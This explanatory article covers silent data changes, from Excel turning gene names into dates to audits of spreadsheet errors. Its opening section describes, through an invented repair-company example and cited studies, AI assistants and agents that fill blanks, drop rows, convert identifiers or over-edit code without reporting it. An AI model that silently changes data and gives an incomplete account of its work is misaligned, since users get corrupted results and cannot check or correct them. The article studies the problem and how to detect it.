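# Silent data changes by AI assistants, and how to detect them

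## What counts as a silent transformation

A silent transformation is a change to data that nobody requested, that the program making it does not report, and that leaves the output looking normal. Spreadsheet software made such changes long before AI assistants existed. In the best-known case, Excel turned gene names into dates in thousands of files that scientists then published. AI assistants, meaning programs built on large language models that edit files and run code for a user, can also convert values to another data type, as well as fill blanks, drop rows or regroup categories while working on a request. Because the resulting table or number looks plausible, the person who receives it has little reason to check it.

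### An invented example

Suppose a repair company keeps a table of 20,000 jobs, one per row, with an identifier, date, branch and cost for each. A manager gives the table to an AI assistant and asks for the average cost per branch. The assistant sends back the averages and a cleaned copy of the table, but its reply doesn't mention three changes it made while cleaning. It turned 27 identifiers, such as MAR7, into dates, filled 400 blank costs with the average of the whole cost column, and dropped 150 other rows because it could not read their dates.

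The 27 identifiers don't affect the averages, because the calculation never uses them. But when someone later matches the cleaned table against the invoices, 27 jobs will be left unmatched.

The filled blanks affect the answer. Suppose one branch has 1,000 jobs, 100 of them with no recorded cost. The 900 known costs average 80 euros, and the company average is 50. Filling the blanks with the company average gives a branch average of (900 × 80 + 100 × 50) / 1,000 = 77 euros, while leaving them out gives 80. Filling moves every branch's average towards the company average, and the more blanks a branch has, the further its average moves.

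The averages did not need the dates, but the 150 missing rows may still affect them. If the rows come from all over the company, the averages will barely change. But if one branch writes its dates in an unusual format, all 150 may be its jobs, and that branch's average will be based only on its remaining jobs.

### Changed data and wrong results

The identifiers underwent autoconversion, in which a program automatically reinterprets an entry as another type, in this case text as a date. Microsoft's support page *Set automatic data conversions* lists four conversions that Excel makes by default. Excel removes leading zeros, so 00123 becomes 123. It also keeps only the first 15 digits of a long number, converts 123E5 to a number in scientific notation, and converts JAN1 to the date January 1.

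Some of these changes are lossy, meaning nobody can undo them from the output alone. Excel turns 12345678901234567890 into 12345678901234500000, and nothing in the second number shows what the last five digits were. Whether other changes can be undone depends on what else the file contains. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) confirmed converted gene names in 987 files. In 166 of them, they found no other information, such as an accession number, that would identify the original name. In the repair company's table, the 150 dropped rows are lost to anyone who has only the cleaned copy. The filled costs are nearly as bad, since rounding the average to whole euros would make them look like real costs. The manager who kept the original file can reverse all of these changes, but only if someone notices them.

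Whether a change can be reversed does not determine how much damage it does. Corruption is a change in what the data mean. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give the example of a recipe in which rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg is harmless, but changing it to 800 g ruins the dish. To score such changes, they had to write a separate comparison program for each of 52 professional domains. General measures of text similarity, including another AI model acting as judge, agreed only moderately with those programs' scores.

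The same edit can be harmless in one file and corrupt another, so judging it requires knowing what the data are for. Stripping the leading zeros from 00123 is harmless if it is a quantity but corrupts it if it is a postcode. Reordering an ingredient list doesn't change the recipe, but order mattered in the government appointment records that Cui and Alexander (2026) gave to six AI models in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. The sorting method affected which record counted as a person's first appointment, and therefore who counted as reappointed.

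A silent error is a wrong result delivered with no sign of failure, whereas corruption is a property of the data. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which an agent called DS-STAR scored zero on data-analysis tasks. (An agent is an AI model that works in several steps and uses tools such as code execution.) In 405 of those runs, about 70%, the agent returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. Some of the errors they describe involve lost data, as when an agent joined two tables on a shared column and a whole year dropped out. In others, the data is unchanged, but the agent picks the wrong subset or calculates the wrong statistic. Silent errors therefore include more than the wrong answers that silent transformations cause, so a count of one can't be used as a count of the other.

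Data can also be damaged while the answer stays right, as with the 27 identifiers, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps leading to it were sound. Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured a related problem in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*. They asked a small model 100 database questions with each of three prompt styles, and checked both the answers and the queries that produced them. The model got 20, 22 and 24 answers right, but 11, 13 and 11 of those came from queries that failed the check. These numbers are small, and the check compared each query with a reference version, so it may have failed some queries that were valid but written differently.

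### Changes nobody asked for

Suppose the manager had told the assistant to fill each blank cost with the branch average, and it had used the company average instead. That would be a requested change done wrongly, and a reviewer could find it by comparing the result with the instruction. That check can completely miss an unrequested change, so the reviewer also needs to compare the result with the original file, since everything outside the request should have stayed the same.

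In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured separately whether a model fixed a bug in computer code and how much else it changed. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair in advance. They used tests to check whether the model had fixed the bug, and subtracted the size of the smallest repair from the size of the model's edit to measure how much else it had changed. In one case, a single line needed correcting, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including code that converts data types and masks missing values. The program passed all its tests. The study is about code, but lines like those act on whatever data the program handles next.

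The boundary is less clear with data, because requests leave some choices open. The manager never said what to do about blank costs, but the assistant has to decide in order to compute an average. Cui and Alexander traced much of the variation in their results to choices about sorting, missing values and which records to keep, which their instructions had not settled. The sensible test is whether the assistant reports its choice. Leaving out 150 rows is a silent transformation if the assistant doesn't mention it, but if it does, the manager can overrule the choice.

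An assistant could also ask first. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents tasks in which two columns were equally plausible prediction targets. The agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks, which is roughly what guessing between two options would produce and so is weak evidence about their skill. More importantly, no agent flagged the ambiguity in any of those cases. Letting the agents ask one question recovered much of the lost performance. But prompts that encouraged questions also led agents to ask about clear tasks, and the agents went back to guessing silently when prompts discouraged questions. The researchers added the ambiguity deliberately, so the study cannot show how often ordinary requests contain it.

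### Why programs guess

Guessing usually saves work. Most people who type 8/2 into a spreadsheet mean a date and would be annoyed to have to say so each time. Programmers have used this idea since at least 1966, when Warren Teitelman's DWIM ("do what I mean") package automatically corrected small slips in users' Lisp code. Microsoft has explained that Excel's defaults should suit most users most of the time, according to an article in The Conversation by the researchers behind the gene-name surveys.

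Leaving data unconverted can also cause problems. In response to customers' frustration with the conversions, Fifadra (2023), a product manager on the Excel team, announced settings to turn them off. Microsoft warns on its support page that numbers Excel then keeps as text may not work in calculations.

How often the guess is right depends on the data. *ptype* (2019), a paper on a tool that infers column types, compared that tool with five others on 610 columns. The tools typed between 61% and 93% of the columns correctly, and dates were among the hardest types for all of them. The researchers chose messy data sets on purpose, so tidy files should give better figures. In the repair company's table, the guess was wrong for 27 of 20,000 identifiers, or about one in 740. A default that is wrong this rarely is useful for most purposes, but its errors are very hard to spot by scrolling through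 the table.

### Errors made and errors caught

How many errors remain in a file depends on how many arise and on what share of them somebody finds. That share is the detection rate, and the relation is simple:

errors that escape = errors made × (1 − detection rate)

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people make few mistakes per spreadsheet cell, but in nine experiments they found on average only 60% of the errors present, missing 40 in 100. Software engineers do the same calculation under the name "defect removal efficiency". *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) puts the average share of defects that American projects removed before delivery at about 85%, which leaves 15 in 100. The number of errors that remain is the number made multiplied by the share missed, so halving the number made does as much good as raising detection from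 60% to 80%.

Suppose the manager compares the number of rows before and after, and notices that 150 are missing. The assistant altered or removed 577 items (27 + 400 + 150), so this check has a detection rate of 26% and misses the other 427. Counted by decision, the manager has caught one change out of three. Either unit works if it is used throughout the calculation, but neither result shows that the check catches all of the dropped rows and none of the other two changes. A detection rate applies to a particular check and a particular kind of error, and an average over several kinds can be badly misleading.

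People also can't tell what their detection rate is in everyday work because, as Panko points out, they know which errors they have fixed but not how many remain. To measure the rate, a tester has to know the true total, usually by planting known errors, called seeded errors.

### What spreadsheets can show about AI assistants

Evidence on silent transformations comes from three places, and it does not transfer freely between them.

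Autoconversion follows a fixed rule, so the same entry in the same version of the program with the same settings should come out the same way every time. Changing the settings can change the result. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found the gene AGO2 turned into a date in August, probably because the software was set to a language such as Italian or Spanish. Autoconversion also leaves a recognisable trace, because dates don't belong in a column of gene names. A script can search for them, which is how the surveys could cover thousands of articles and find at least one converted name in about 31% of those with Excel gene lists. That figure is not a rate per cell, and it leaves out changes with no such trace, like a missing zero.

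Audits of working spreadsheets mostly find mistakes that people make when they build formulas, so their error rates are of little use for estimating how often software alters data. Panko writes that "spreadsheet programs are not error-prone. People are error prone." That describes the audits fairly, although the gene names show that programs introduce errors too. The audits are more useful on detection, because people also read an AI assistant's output. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) separates planning errors, which happen before anyone types in a cell, from typing slips, and notes that planning errors are less likely to leave anything visible on the sheet. A dropped row also leaves nothing visible, so reviewers who see only the cleaned table will probably do worse on dropped rows than the 60% average suggests.

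AI assistants have no fixed rule of this kind. Cui and Alexander ran the same task 480 times across different models and settings, and results differed between runs of the same model with the same prompt, data and settings, even at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected about 5,000 analyses of three data sets, each with a fixed hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents told to hunt for support. Laban and colleagues found that documents were damaged more when they were larger, when the interaction was longer and when irrelevant files were present.

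An assistant's error rate is therefore an average over one set of models, tasks and prompts, and the models in these tests already have successors. One clean run does not guarantee that the next will be clean. An assistant's changes also leave no standard trace to search for, except where its code calls a tool that guesses data types by rule. The old autoconversions can then reappear, and a search for stray dates would still find the manager's 27 identifiers, but not the filled-in costs or the missing rows.

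## How spreadsheet software turned gene names into dates

Biologists refer to a gene by a short symbol, such as SEPT2 for Septin 2, and publish tables of these symbols, sometimes thousands of rows long, alongside their papers. Excel converts about 30 of the human gene symbols to dates. Because the tables are public, researchers could count how often these errors were published.

### From SEPT2 to 2-Sep to 46267

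When someone types or pastes data into Excel, or opens a text file in it, Excel checks whether each entry could be a number or a date. SEPT2 looks like a month followed by a day, so Excel reads it as 2 September. Because the entry has no year, Excel adds the current one, as Office Watch's *Avoid Date and Number Mistakes with better data conversion in Excel 365/2024* explains for the symbol MARCH1.

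Excel then replaces the text with a number, because it stores every date as a count of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1. SEPT2 entered in a spreadsheet in 2026 becomes 46267. The cell displays this number as the date 2-Sep, and a biologist who notices it might still guess the original gene name.

That clue disappears if someone changes the column's format to "number" or "text", perhaps hoping to get the names back. The cell then shows 46267, because Excel stored only that number, and saving the file makes the change permanent. A year earlier the same symbol would have become 45902, so the number depends on both the gene and the year of conversion. The number is also harder to notice than a date, because many databases identify genes by number.

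### Scientific notation and other languages

The first published account of the problem covered a second kind of misreading as well. Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004), in *Mistaken Identifiers*, described what happens to the labels that the Japanese research institute RIKEN gives to DNA clones. Some of these labels consist of seven digits, the letter E and two more digits, which is how a computer writes a number in scientific notation. Excel therefore reads 2310009E13 as 2310009 × 10¹³ and displays 2.31E+19. (The 2004 paper prints 2.31E+13, apparently a slip. *Escape Excel*, a paper on a tool that prevents such conversions, shows the similar label 2610100E13 turning into a 20-digit number.)

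Zeeberg and colleagues found more than 2,000 labels of this form in a set of 60,770, or about 3%. The E marks a row on a laboratory plate. Row E holds one in eight of the clones on a standard eight-row plate, so a laboratory that labels clones only by plate and position could lose 12.5% of its labels this way.

The software's language also affects which symbols it converts to dates. Abeysooriya and colleagues found that AGO2 had become a date in August, MEI1 had become May-01, probably because "mei" is Dutch for May, and TAMM41 had become Jan-41, which fits "tammikuu", Finnish for January. Someone who tests every symbol in an English copy of Excel will still miss some names that a copy in another language converts. In another file, the protein name jun-1 had become May-31, and they suspect that the spreadsheet read it as June minus one.

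### Why the original name is hard to recover

Zeeberg and colleagues called these conversions irreversible, and often the original label can't be recovered from the displayed value alone. Excel rounds 2.310009E+19 to two decimals for display, so 10,000 different labels ending in E13 would all appear as 2.31E+19. The missing digits may still be stored in the workbook, but they are lost in a printed table.

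A date loses less information, but two genes can end up as the same date. *Gene Updater* (Koh, Ooi and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 human gene symbols with the dates Excel turns them into. Both MARC1 and MARCH1 become Mar-01, and both MARC2 and MARCH2 become Mar-02, although the MARC genes play a part in nitric oxide metabolism and the MARCH genes help to tag proteins with a molecule called ubiquitin. The order of day and month adds another ambiguity. *Truke, a web tool* (Mallona and Peinado, 2017) presents a program that turns dates back into gene symbols, and its results depend on which order the user selects. For example, 9/3/2010 points to a gene called MAR9 if it means 9 March, but it could also mean 3 September.

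Recovery therefore depends on whether the file has another column that identifies the gene. Koh and colleagues tried their repair tool on 28 files with date errors, and it restored the names in 22. The other six contained Mar-01 or Mar-02 and had no column of gene descriptions to show which gene was meant. Other columns can identify a gene even when the date has no visible connection to it. One file that Abeysooriya and colleagues opened had entries such as Feb-97 and Aug-98 in its gene column, and these could be identified as MARCH and SEPT genes only from the neighbouring columns.

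### The record from 2004 to 2020

Zeeberg and colleagues found the problem while testing two of their programs that look up genes by name. Some names kept coming back as "unknown", and they traced these to Excel. They listed 30 symbols that Excel turned into dates, among them DEC1, a possible target for cancer therapy. They also found converted names in LocusLink, a carefully curated public database, which had imported them from another data set. They published a script for finding such errors and asked for the conversions to be off by default. But they had no estimate of how common the errors were, and wrote that there was no way to know how many experiments were affected.

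Ziemann and colleagues made the first large count in 2016. They wrote a script that downloaded 35,175 supplementary Excel files from 18 journals, covering 2005 to 2015. The script treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and numbers in scientific notation. The researchers opened every file the script flagged and discarded ten false alarms. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. In *BMC Bioinformatics*, the journal that had published the 2004 warning, the share was 13.8%.

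In a 2021 survey, Abeysooriya and colleagues, with Ziemann again on the team, examined whether the attention the 2016 paper received had changed anything. They took all 166,139 articles from 2014 to 2020 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, that had a word beginning "genom" in the title or abstract. Of these, 11,117 had gene lists in Excel files, and 3,436 of those (30.9%) contained errors. The yearly share ranged from 28.1% in 2018 to 32.9% in 2015 but showed no trend, with 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020.

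The number of papers with errors rose from 282 in 2014 to 698 in 2020, but the number of papers with gene lists also rose, and the error rate did not increase. Two of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that the problem was getting worse, which is true only of the number of affected papers.

Four people spent a few weeks opening the 5,136 files that the new script had flagged. They rejected 34 of the 3,470 suspected papers, so about 1% of the flagged papers were false positives. This check did not measure how many errors the script missed, because nobody opened a sample of the files it had not flagged. The script could not find gene lists that ran across a row instead of down a column, for example. The true rate among these papers is therefore probably somewhat higher than 30.9%. The survey also left out papers behind paywalls and about 95% of the archive, where the rate could be higher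 or lower.

### What the first scan missed

The 2016 script looked for dates and scientific notation, but not for the five-digit numbers that appear when someone reformats a converted cell. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledged this as an oversight and extended the script. They then classified the errors in 2,160 of the affected files from the new survey:

| Form of the error | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
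| Short date, such as 1-Mar | 1,797 | 83.2% |
| Five-digit number | 340 | 15.7% |
| Full date, such as 01/03/2016 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scientific notation | 4 | 0.2% |

A five-digit number in a gene column may not have started as a gene name, so the researchers formatted these numbers as dates to check. In 292 of the 340 files, the dates fell in March or September, as expected if the numbers came from MARCH and SEPT genes.

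The five-digit numbers explain only part of the difference between the two surveys, although the researchers concluded that they were common enough to account for it. If the new script had missed 15.7% of the affected papers, the rate would have been about 26%, still well above 19.6%. The researchers also named the wider choice of journals as a cause, and figures for single journals suggest that it matters. In *BMC Genomics*, which both surveys covered, the rate rose from 19.7% to 25.2%, and the same correction lowers the later figure to about 21%. The gap is larger in *PLOS ONE*, where the rate rose from 17% to 22% after the correction. The surveys also covered different periods, so comparing them cannot show whether the errors became more common after 2016. The second survey's yearly figures are better evidence on that question because they all come from one script.

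Opening every flagged file by hand protected the 2016 survey against false alarms, but even this careful check could mislead, because it could not reveal a form of error that the script had never searched for.

### What the 31% is a share of

The same 3,436 papers give very different percentages depending on what one divides by:

| Group of papers | Number | Share with converted gene names |
|---|---|---|
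| All papers screened | 166,139 | 2.1% |
| Papers with Excel files | 32,841 | 10.5% |
| Papers with gene lists in Excel | 11,117 | 30.9% |

The middle row is uncertain because Abeysooriya and colleagues describe the 32,841 as publications in their text but as files in their table. If they are files, fewer than 32,841 papers had Excel files, and the share is higher than 10.5%.

The last row is the relevant one for someone about to download a gene list, because it excludes papers without gene lists, which had no gene names to corrupt. That row counts papers, and a paper may have several files. Of the 23,670 Excel files with gene lists, 5,086 (about 21%) contained errors.

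The share of names that Excel changed is far smaller than any of these figures. In ten of the journals that Ziemann and colleagues screened in 2016, 933 affected files contained 21,251 converted names, or about 23 per file. A complete list of human genes has roughly 20,000 protein-coding entries. If Excel converts 27 of them, it changes about one in 740, the same proportion of identifiers that were damaged in the repair company's table.

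Such a low rate per name can produce a high rate per paper because a paper counts as having an error if even one name was converted. Suppose genes are picked at random from 20,000, of which 27 have vulnerable names. A list of 100 genes then has a 13% chance of containing at least one vulnerable name, and a list of 1,000 has a 74% chance. Real lists are not random, and a vulnerable name only changes if it passes through a program that converts it. But list length would help explain why prestigious journals did worse than others in the 2021 survey. In *Cell*, 39 of 74 papers with gene lists had errors. The researchers think papers in such journals have more and longer lists, though they did not test this.

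### Warnings and new names

Publicity has worked less well than the other remedies. The 2004 paper described the problem and several ways around it, but twelve years later one paper in five still had errors. The 2016 paper drew wide attention in the technology press and on social media, but the rate stayed flat for the next four years. Part of the reason may be that users have to apply the workarounds carefully every time. For example, formatting a column as text before pasting prevents the conversion, but Zeeberg and colleagues found that this failed for text copied from Microsoft Word unless the user also chose a special paste command.

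The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which assigns the official names of human genes, changed the names instead. *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2020) set out the policy. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1, which Excel does not convert to dates. The committee otherwise tries to keep symbols stable, because doctors and patients now use them too, but it makes an exception for symbols that interfere with handling data. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the committee changed 27 symbols in all after consulting the researchers who worked on those genes.

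Some scientists objected that Microsoft should have changed Excel instead. According to a report by the Progress Educational Trust, Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, replied that gene lists were a small part of Excel's use, so Microsoft had little incentive to change a feature that many others rely on.

Renaming has an advantage over warnings because it requires no effort from the person who opens the file. But it only protects files that use the new names, and Koh and colleagues noted in 2022 that most published gene expression data still had the old ones. It also doesn't protect symbols that look like dates in other languages, or the gene names of most other species. Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded the gene names of all the animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms in a large public database into Excel, which converted 1,544 names from 104 species and strains. Mouse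 and rat genes have new names, but zebrafish and fruit fly genes did not when the survey appeared.

### Excel's settings and other programs

Microsoft eventually added settings that let users turn off Excel's automatic conversions, but it left the conversions on by default. The first version of the settings, in 2022, covered the default conversions other than dates. The date option came with the version that Microsoft released widely on 19 October 2023, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023).

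Excel still runs all the conversions unless the user disables them, and disabling them does not cover every case. Microsoft warns that the date option applies only to unbroken strings such as JAN1, while JAN-1 or JAN 1 may still become dates. Hyphenated names such as Oct-4 and jun-1 therefore remain at risk. The settings do not directly affect data imported through Power Query, Excel's separate import tool, which has its own way of specifying formats. Fifadra also lists as a known issue that users cannot disable the conversions while a macro (a small program inside a workbook) is running.

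A warning may be a more useful change for most people. When someone opens a text file, such as a CSV file, and Excel is about to convert something in it, a dialog box lists the conversions and offers to open the file without them. The box appears by default, according to Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel*. Conversions on opening a CSV file are therefore no longer silent, unless the user switches the box off or clicks through it out of habit. MrExcel's *Excel 2024* notes that the warning does not appear when someone types data or pastes it from another program, so those conversions are still silent.

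The settings also apply only to one person's copy of Excel. A CSV file contains only characters, with no record of which columns are text, so a researcher who has turned off all automatic conversions can send an intact file to a colleague whose copy of Excel converts it.

Switching to another program can help, but the right choice has changed over time. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets left gene names alone when they typed or pasted them, and that LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, offered no permanent way to stop the conversion. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested four programs in 2021, Google Sheets and Excel both converted gene names, whether they typed them, pasted them or opened a text file. LibreOffice and another free program, Gnumeric, did not. They tried only a handful of symbols in one version of each program, so the test is worth repeating before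 relying on the result today. They preferred to avoid spreadsheets and analyse data with scripts in R or Python. These languages do not turn gene names into dates, although their data libraries make other type conversions.

It is unknown whether the new names and settings have reduced the errors, because no survey comparable to the one from 2021 appears to cover the years since 2020. Ziemann's group set up an automatic scan that reports new cases every month, and Koh and colleagues cite it as finding about 50 to 100 affected papers a month in 2022. The 698 papers of 2020 amount to 58 a month, so the count shows no sign of a fall, but the error rate can't be calculated without the number of papers with gene lists. Koh and colleagues also checked files that 11 journals published in June 2022, and found date errors in 28 of the 81 files with gene symbols, or 35%. This sample covers only one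 month, and 18 of the 28 files with errors came from *Nature Communications*. Both figures predate the 2023 date setting.

### Whether the errors matter

Critics argue that the errors rarely change a paper's conclusions. About 30 of the roughly 44,000 genes in the human genome are vulnerable, according to The Conversation, and a typical study draws its conclusions from patterns across many genes. Ziemann himself conceded in 2016 that the conversions were "still annoying" but affected only about two dozen genes, according to Quartz's *Years of genomics research is riddled with errors*.

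Researchers reply, first, that the errors affect people who reuse the files. Programs that look up genes by symbol do not recognise a date, so the gene drops out of the next analysis. Second, the losses are concentrated, because Excel converts whole families of related genes together. Koh and colleagues found that the vulnerable genes play a part in cell division and in tagging proteins, among other processes. A study of cell division could therefore lose most of its septin genes at once, even though the share of all genes lost is tiny. However, neither Koh and colleagues nor the survey researchers reran any published analysis to see whether its result changed, so there is no count of conclusions that these errors have overturned.

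The errors are also good evidence that people do little to check such files. They got past the researchers, reviewers and editors of more than 3,000 papers, and in several files from the 2016 survey they were in the first few lines. Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of relying on spreadsheets for large data sets, where mistakes arise silently and are very hard to find. It is harder to say what other errors got through in the same way. Sorting a gene column brings any dates to the top, but it would not reveal a wrong measurement in the next column. Abeysooriya and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically measured how often other spreadsheet errors occur in biomedical research, so they have to use figures from audits of spreadsheets in businesses and hospitals.

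## How many errors audits find in working spreadsheets

These audits examine spreadsheets in everyday use, such as budgets, tax calculations and financial models, mostly for mistakes in formulas. In both main bodies of evidence, about 94% of working spreadsheets contain at least one error. They give different figures for the share of cells that are wrong, and the researchers disagree about how much the errors matter.

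### Two bodies of evidence

Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, has collected other people's studies of spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. His 2016 compilation includes 85 working spreadsheets. Inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, spent several days on each and found errors in 94% of them. The compilation also includes 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for set tasks. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an original error. Panko finds this rate unsurprising, because programmers made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code in four large collections of software inspections.

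The other evidence comes from audits that three researchers at Dartmouth College organised themselves. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports the results of trained students and recent graduates examining 50 working spreadsheets. The auditors found no errors in three of the spreadsheets and 4,855 error cells in the other 47 (94%). The error cells make up 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas in the sample, or about 0.8% under a stricter definition of error.

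Panko's 3.9% is therefore two to five times the Dartmouth figure. Part of the gap comes from comparing laboratory exercises with working files. Panko's 2016 table gives cell error rates for only three working spreadsheets. Those rates, 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%, are much closer to the Dartmouth figure.

### What counts as an error

The most common error in the Dartmouth audits was hard-coding, or typing a number directly into a formula, which accounted for 2,111 of the 4,855 error cells. A formula that multiplies a price by 1.2 to add 20% tax gives the right answer today, but whoever updates the tax rate later may overlook it. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) reports that the error rate falls from 1.79% to 0.87% if only wrong results count, so about half of the error cells showed the correct number.

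Panko's compilation has a similar problem. Of its 85 spreadsheets, 30 come from a report by Lawrence and Lee on models for financing large projects. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, point out that the auditors in that report raised "issues" about 6.9% of the distinct formulas in first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. Some of those issues may not have been errors, and the 6.9% rate is for first drafts rather than working spreadsheets.

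Leaving out those 30 models barely changes the headline figure, since about 50 of the other 55 spreadsheets (91%) had errors. It affects the average cell error rate of 5.2% that Panko gave in an earlier version much more, because the 30 models made up 70% of the sample behind that rate. In their review, Powell and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too inconsistent for a reliable estimate of how common errors are.

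The share of spreadsheets found faulty can also depend on what counts as an error. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), a paper he first presented in 2000, Panko reports errors in only 24% of 367 audited spreadsheets, but in at least 86% of those in the most recent audits. He attributes the increase to better audit methods. However, his totals match the audits described in the Dartmouth review if 273 of the 367 were small-business tax returns. British tax inspectors had found errors in 10.7% of those returns, counting only errors that required the business to pay more tax. This narrow definition probably lowered the overall figure as much as weak methods did.

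### Which cells go into the rate

People usually write a spreadsheet formula once and copy it along a row or down a column, so one mistake can appear in many cells. The Dartmouth auditors counted every affected cell, and their 4,855 error cells came from 483 separate mistakes, about ten per mistake. Laboratory researchers usually count an error once, where it first occurs. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* calls this the "original sin" method. In that study, an error that appeared in both years of a two-year forecast counted as one.

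A rough calculation suggests that much of the gap between the error rates of working and laboratory spreadsheets comes from how formulas are counted. The median Dartmouth spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 distinct ones, depending on which program counted them. Among spreadsheets with any mistakes, the median number of separate mistakes was seven. Seven mistakes in 105 to 193 distinct formulas is a rate of about 4% to 7%, or 2% to 4% without the hard-coded numbers. Medians can't give a precise rate for the whole sample, but by this measure the working spreadsheets look about as error-prone as the laboratory ones.

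Other audits calculated error rates from different totals. Bradley and McDaid note that one of the rates in Panko's earlier compilation covers only high-risk formulas, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the spreadsheet. A cell error rate is hard to interpret unless its source explains which cells the total includes and whether it counts copies separately.

### How the spreadsheets were chosen and how long the audits took

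None of these audits used a random sample. Companies are more likely to pay for an audit of a large or important model, and a large model has more places for an error. The Dartmouth researchers took spreadsheets from consulting companies, a bank, a college, a state agency and an energy firm, and found others on the web. Laboratory spreadsheets are usually small, and nobody uses them afterward, so errors that people would notice in daily work remain.

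The Dartmouth auditors spent between 0.8 and 15.3 hours on each spreadsheet, with a mean of 3.25 hours, including the time to run two auditing programs and record the errors. They couldn't question the people who had built the spreadsheets, so they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula when they weren't sure it was wrong.

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, which Panko co-wrote, argues that the auditors may have missed many errors. Audits at one accounting firm took 25 to 75 hours for spreadsheets of moderate size, and software inspectors find far fewer errors when they read more than 100 to 200 lines an hour. At that pace, an auditor can read 325 to 650 formulas in 3.25 hours, which covers the distinct formulas in the median Dartmouth spreadsheet but not all of their copies. The objection is therefore strongest for the largest files,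 and for mistakes that only someone who knows the business would recognise.

Powell and his colleagues did not claim to have found every error. If their auditors caught 60% of the wrong results, the average in experiments, the true rate would be about 1.5% (0.87% / 0.6).

### How small rates add up

A result that depends on many cells is wrong far more often than any one of them. If each cell has a probability p of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error in n cells is

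1 − (1 − p)^n

At the laboratory rate of 3.9%, a result that depends on 100 cells has a 1 − 0.961^100 = 98% chance of at least one error. The lower rates from the Dartmouth audits still give high figures:

| Cell error rate | Result depends on 25 cells | Result depends on 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (laboratory studies) | 63% | 98% |
| 1.79% (Dartmouth audits, all errors) | 36% | 84% |
| 0.87% (Dartmouth audits, wrong results only) | 20% | 58% |

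Panko uses this reasoning to argue that a large spreadsheet almost certainly has at least one wrong final figure. Chains of 100 cells are plausible in practice. He cites a set of 9,120 spreadsheets from the energy company Enron that averaged about 2,200 formula cells each.

But errors in real spreadsheets aren't independent because, as Bradley and McDaid point out, a copied formula shares the errors of the original. Suppose the 100 cells contain ten different formulas, each filling ten cells, and the copies of each formula are always right or wrong together. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.961^10, or 33%. The 98% figure applies only if somebody wrote all 100 formulas separately.

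Errors also cluster by author and by file. Suppose half of all spreadsheets had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 7.8%. The average would still be 3.9%, but only about half of the results that depend on 100 cells would depend on a faulty one. Finally, the formula gives the chance that an error is present. The chance that the final figure is wrong is lower, because some errors have no effect.

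### The effect of errors on results

The Dartmouth researchers Powell, Lawson and Baker measured these effects in a separate study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007). They recruited two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Five volunteers from each organization supplied one spreadsheet apiece, preferably one they had built in the past year and understood well. Two researchers audited each file independently, pooled their findings and discussed every suspected problem with the developer. They then corrected the confirmed errors one at a time and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed.

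The auditors raised 381 issues, of which 117 proved to be errors after the discussions with developers. Of these errors, 47 had no effect on the results and 70 had some. (The paper misprints 117 as 177 in one sentence, and Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, repeats the misprint. The tables in both papers give 117, which is also the sum of the figures for the individual spreadsheets.)

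Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, and five had only errors that changed no numbers. The other 11 (44%) had at least one error that changed a number. Of the 66 changes that the researchers could express as percentages, 47 were below 10% and four were above 100%. The largest error in money terms changed a figure by more than $110 million.

Fewer than a third of the issues were errors, so rates that count issues may overstate how common errors are. If the same share applied to the project-finance models, their rate would fall from 6.9% to about 2%. But the developers helped judge their own work and may have been lenient.

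The errors were also clustered. Two spreadsheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while all five from a small consulting company had none. The researchers had asked for files with at least 250 formulas. If errors occurred independently in 0.87% of formulas, about 11% of files with 250 formulas would have no errors, and the share would be lower for larger files. At most three of the 25 files would then be expected to have no errors, but the auditors found nine. The comparison is rough, because some files did not fit the request and the auditors may have missed errors, but it suggests that the independence formula overstates how many spreadsheets contain an error.

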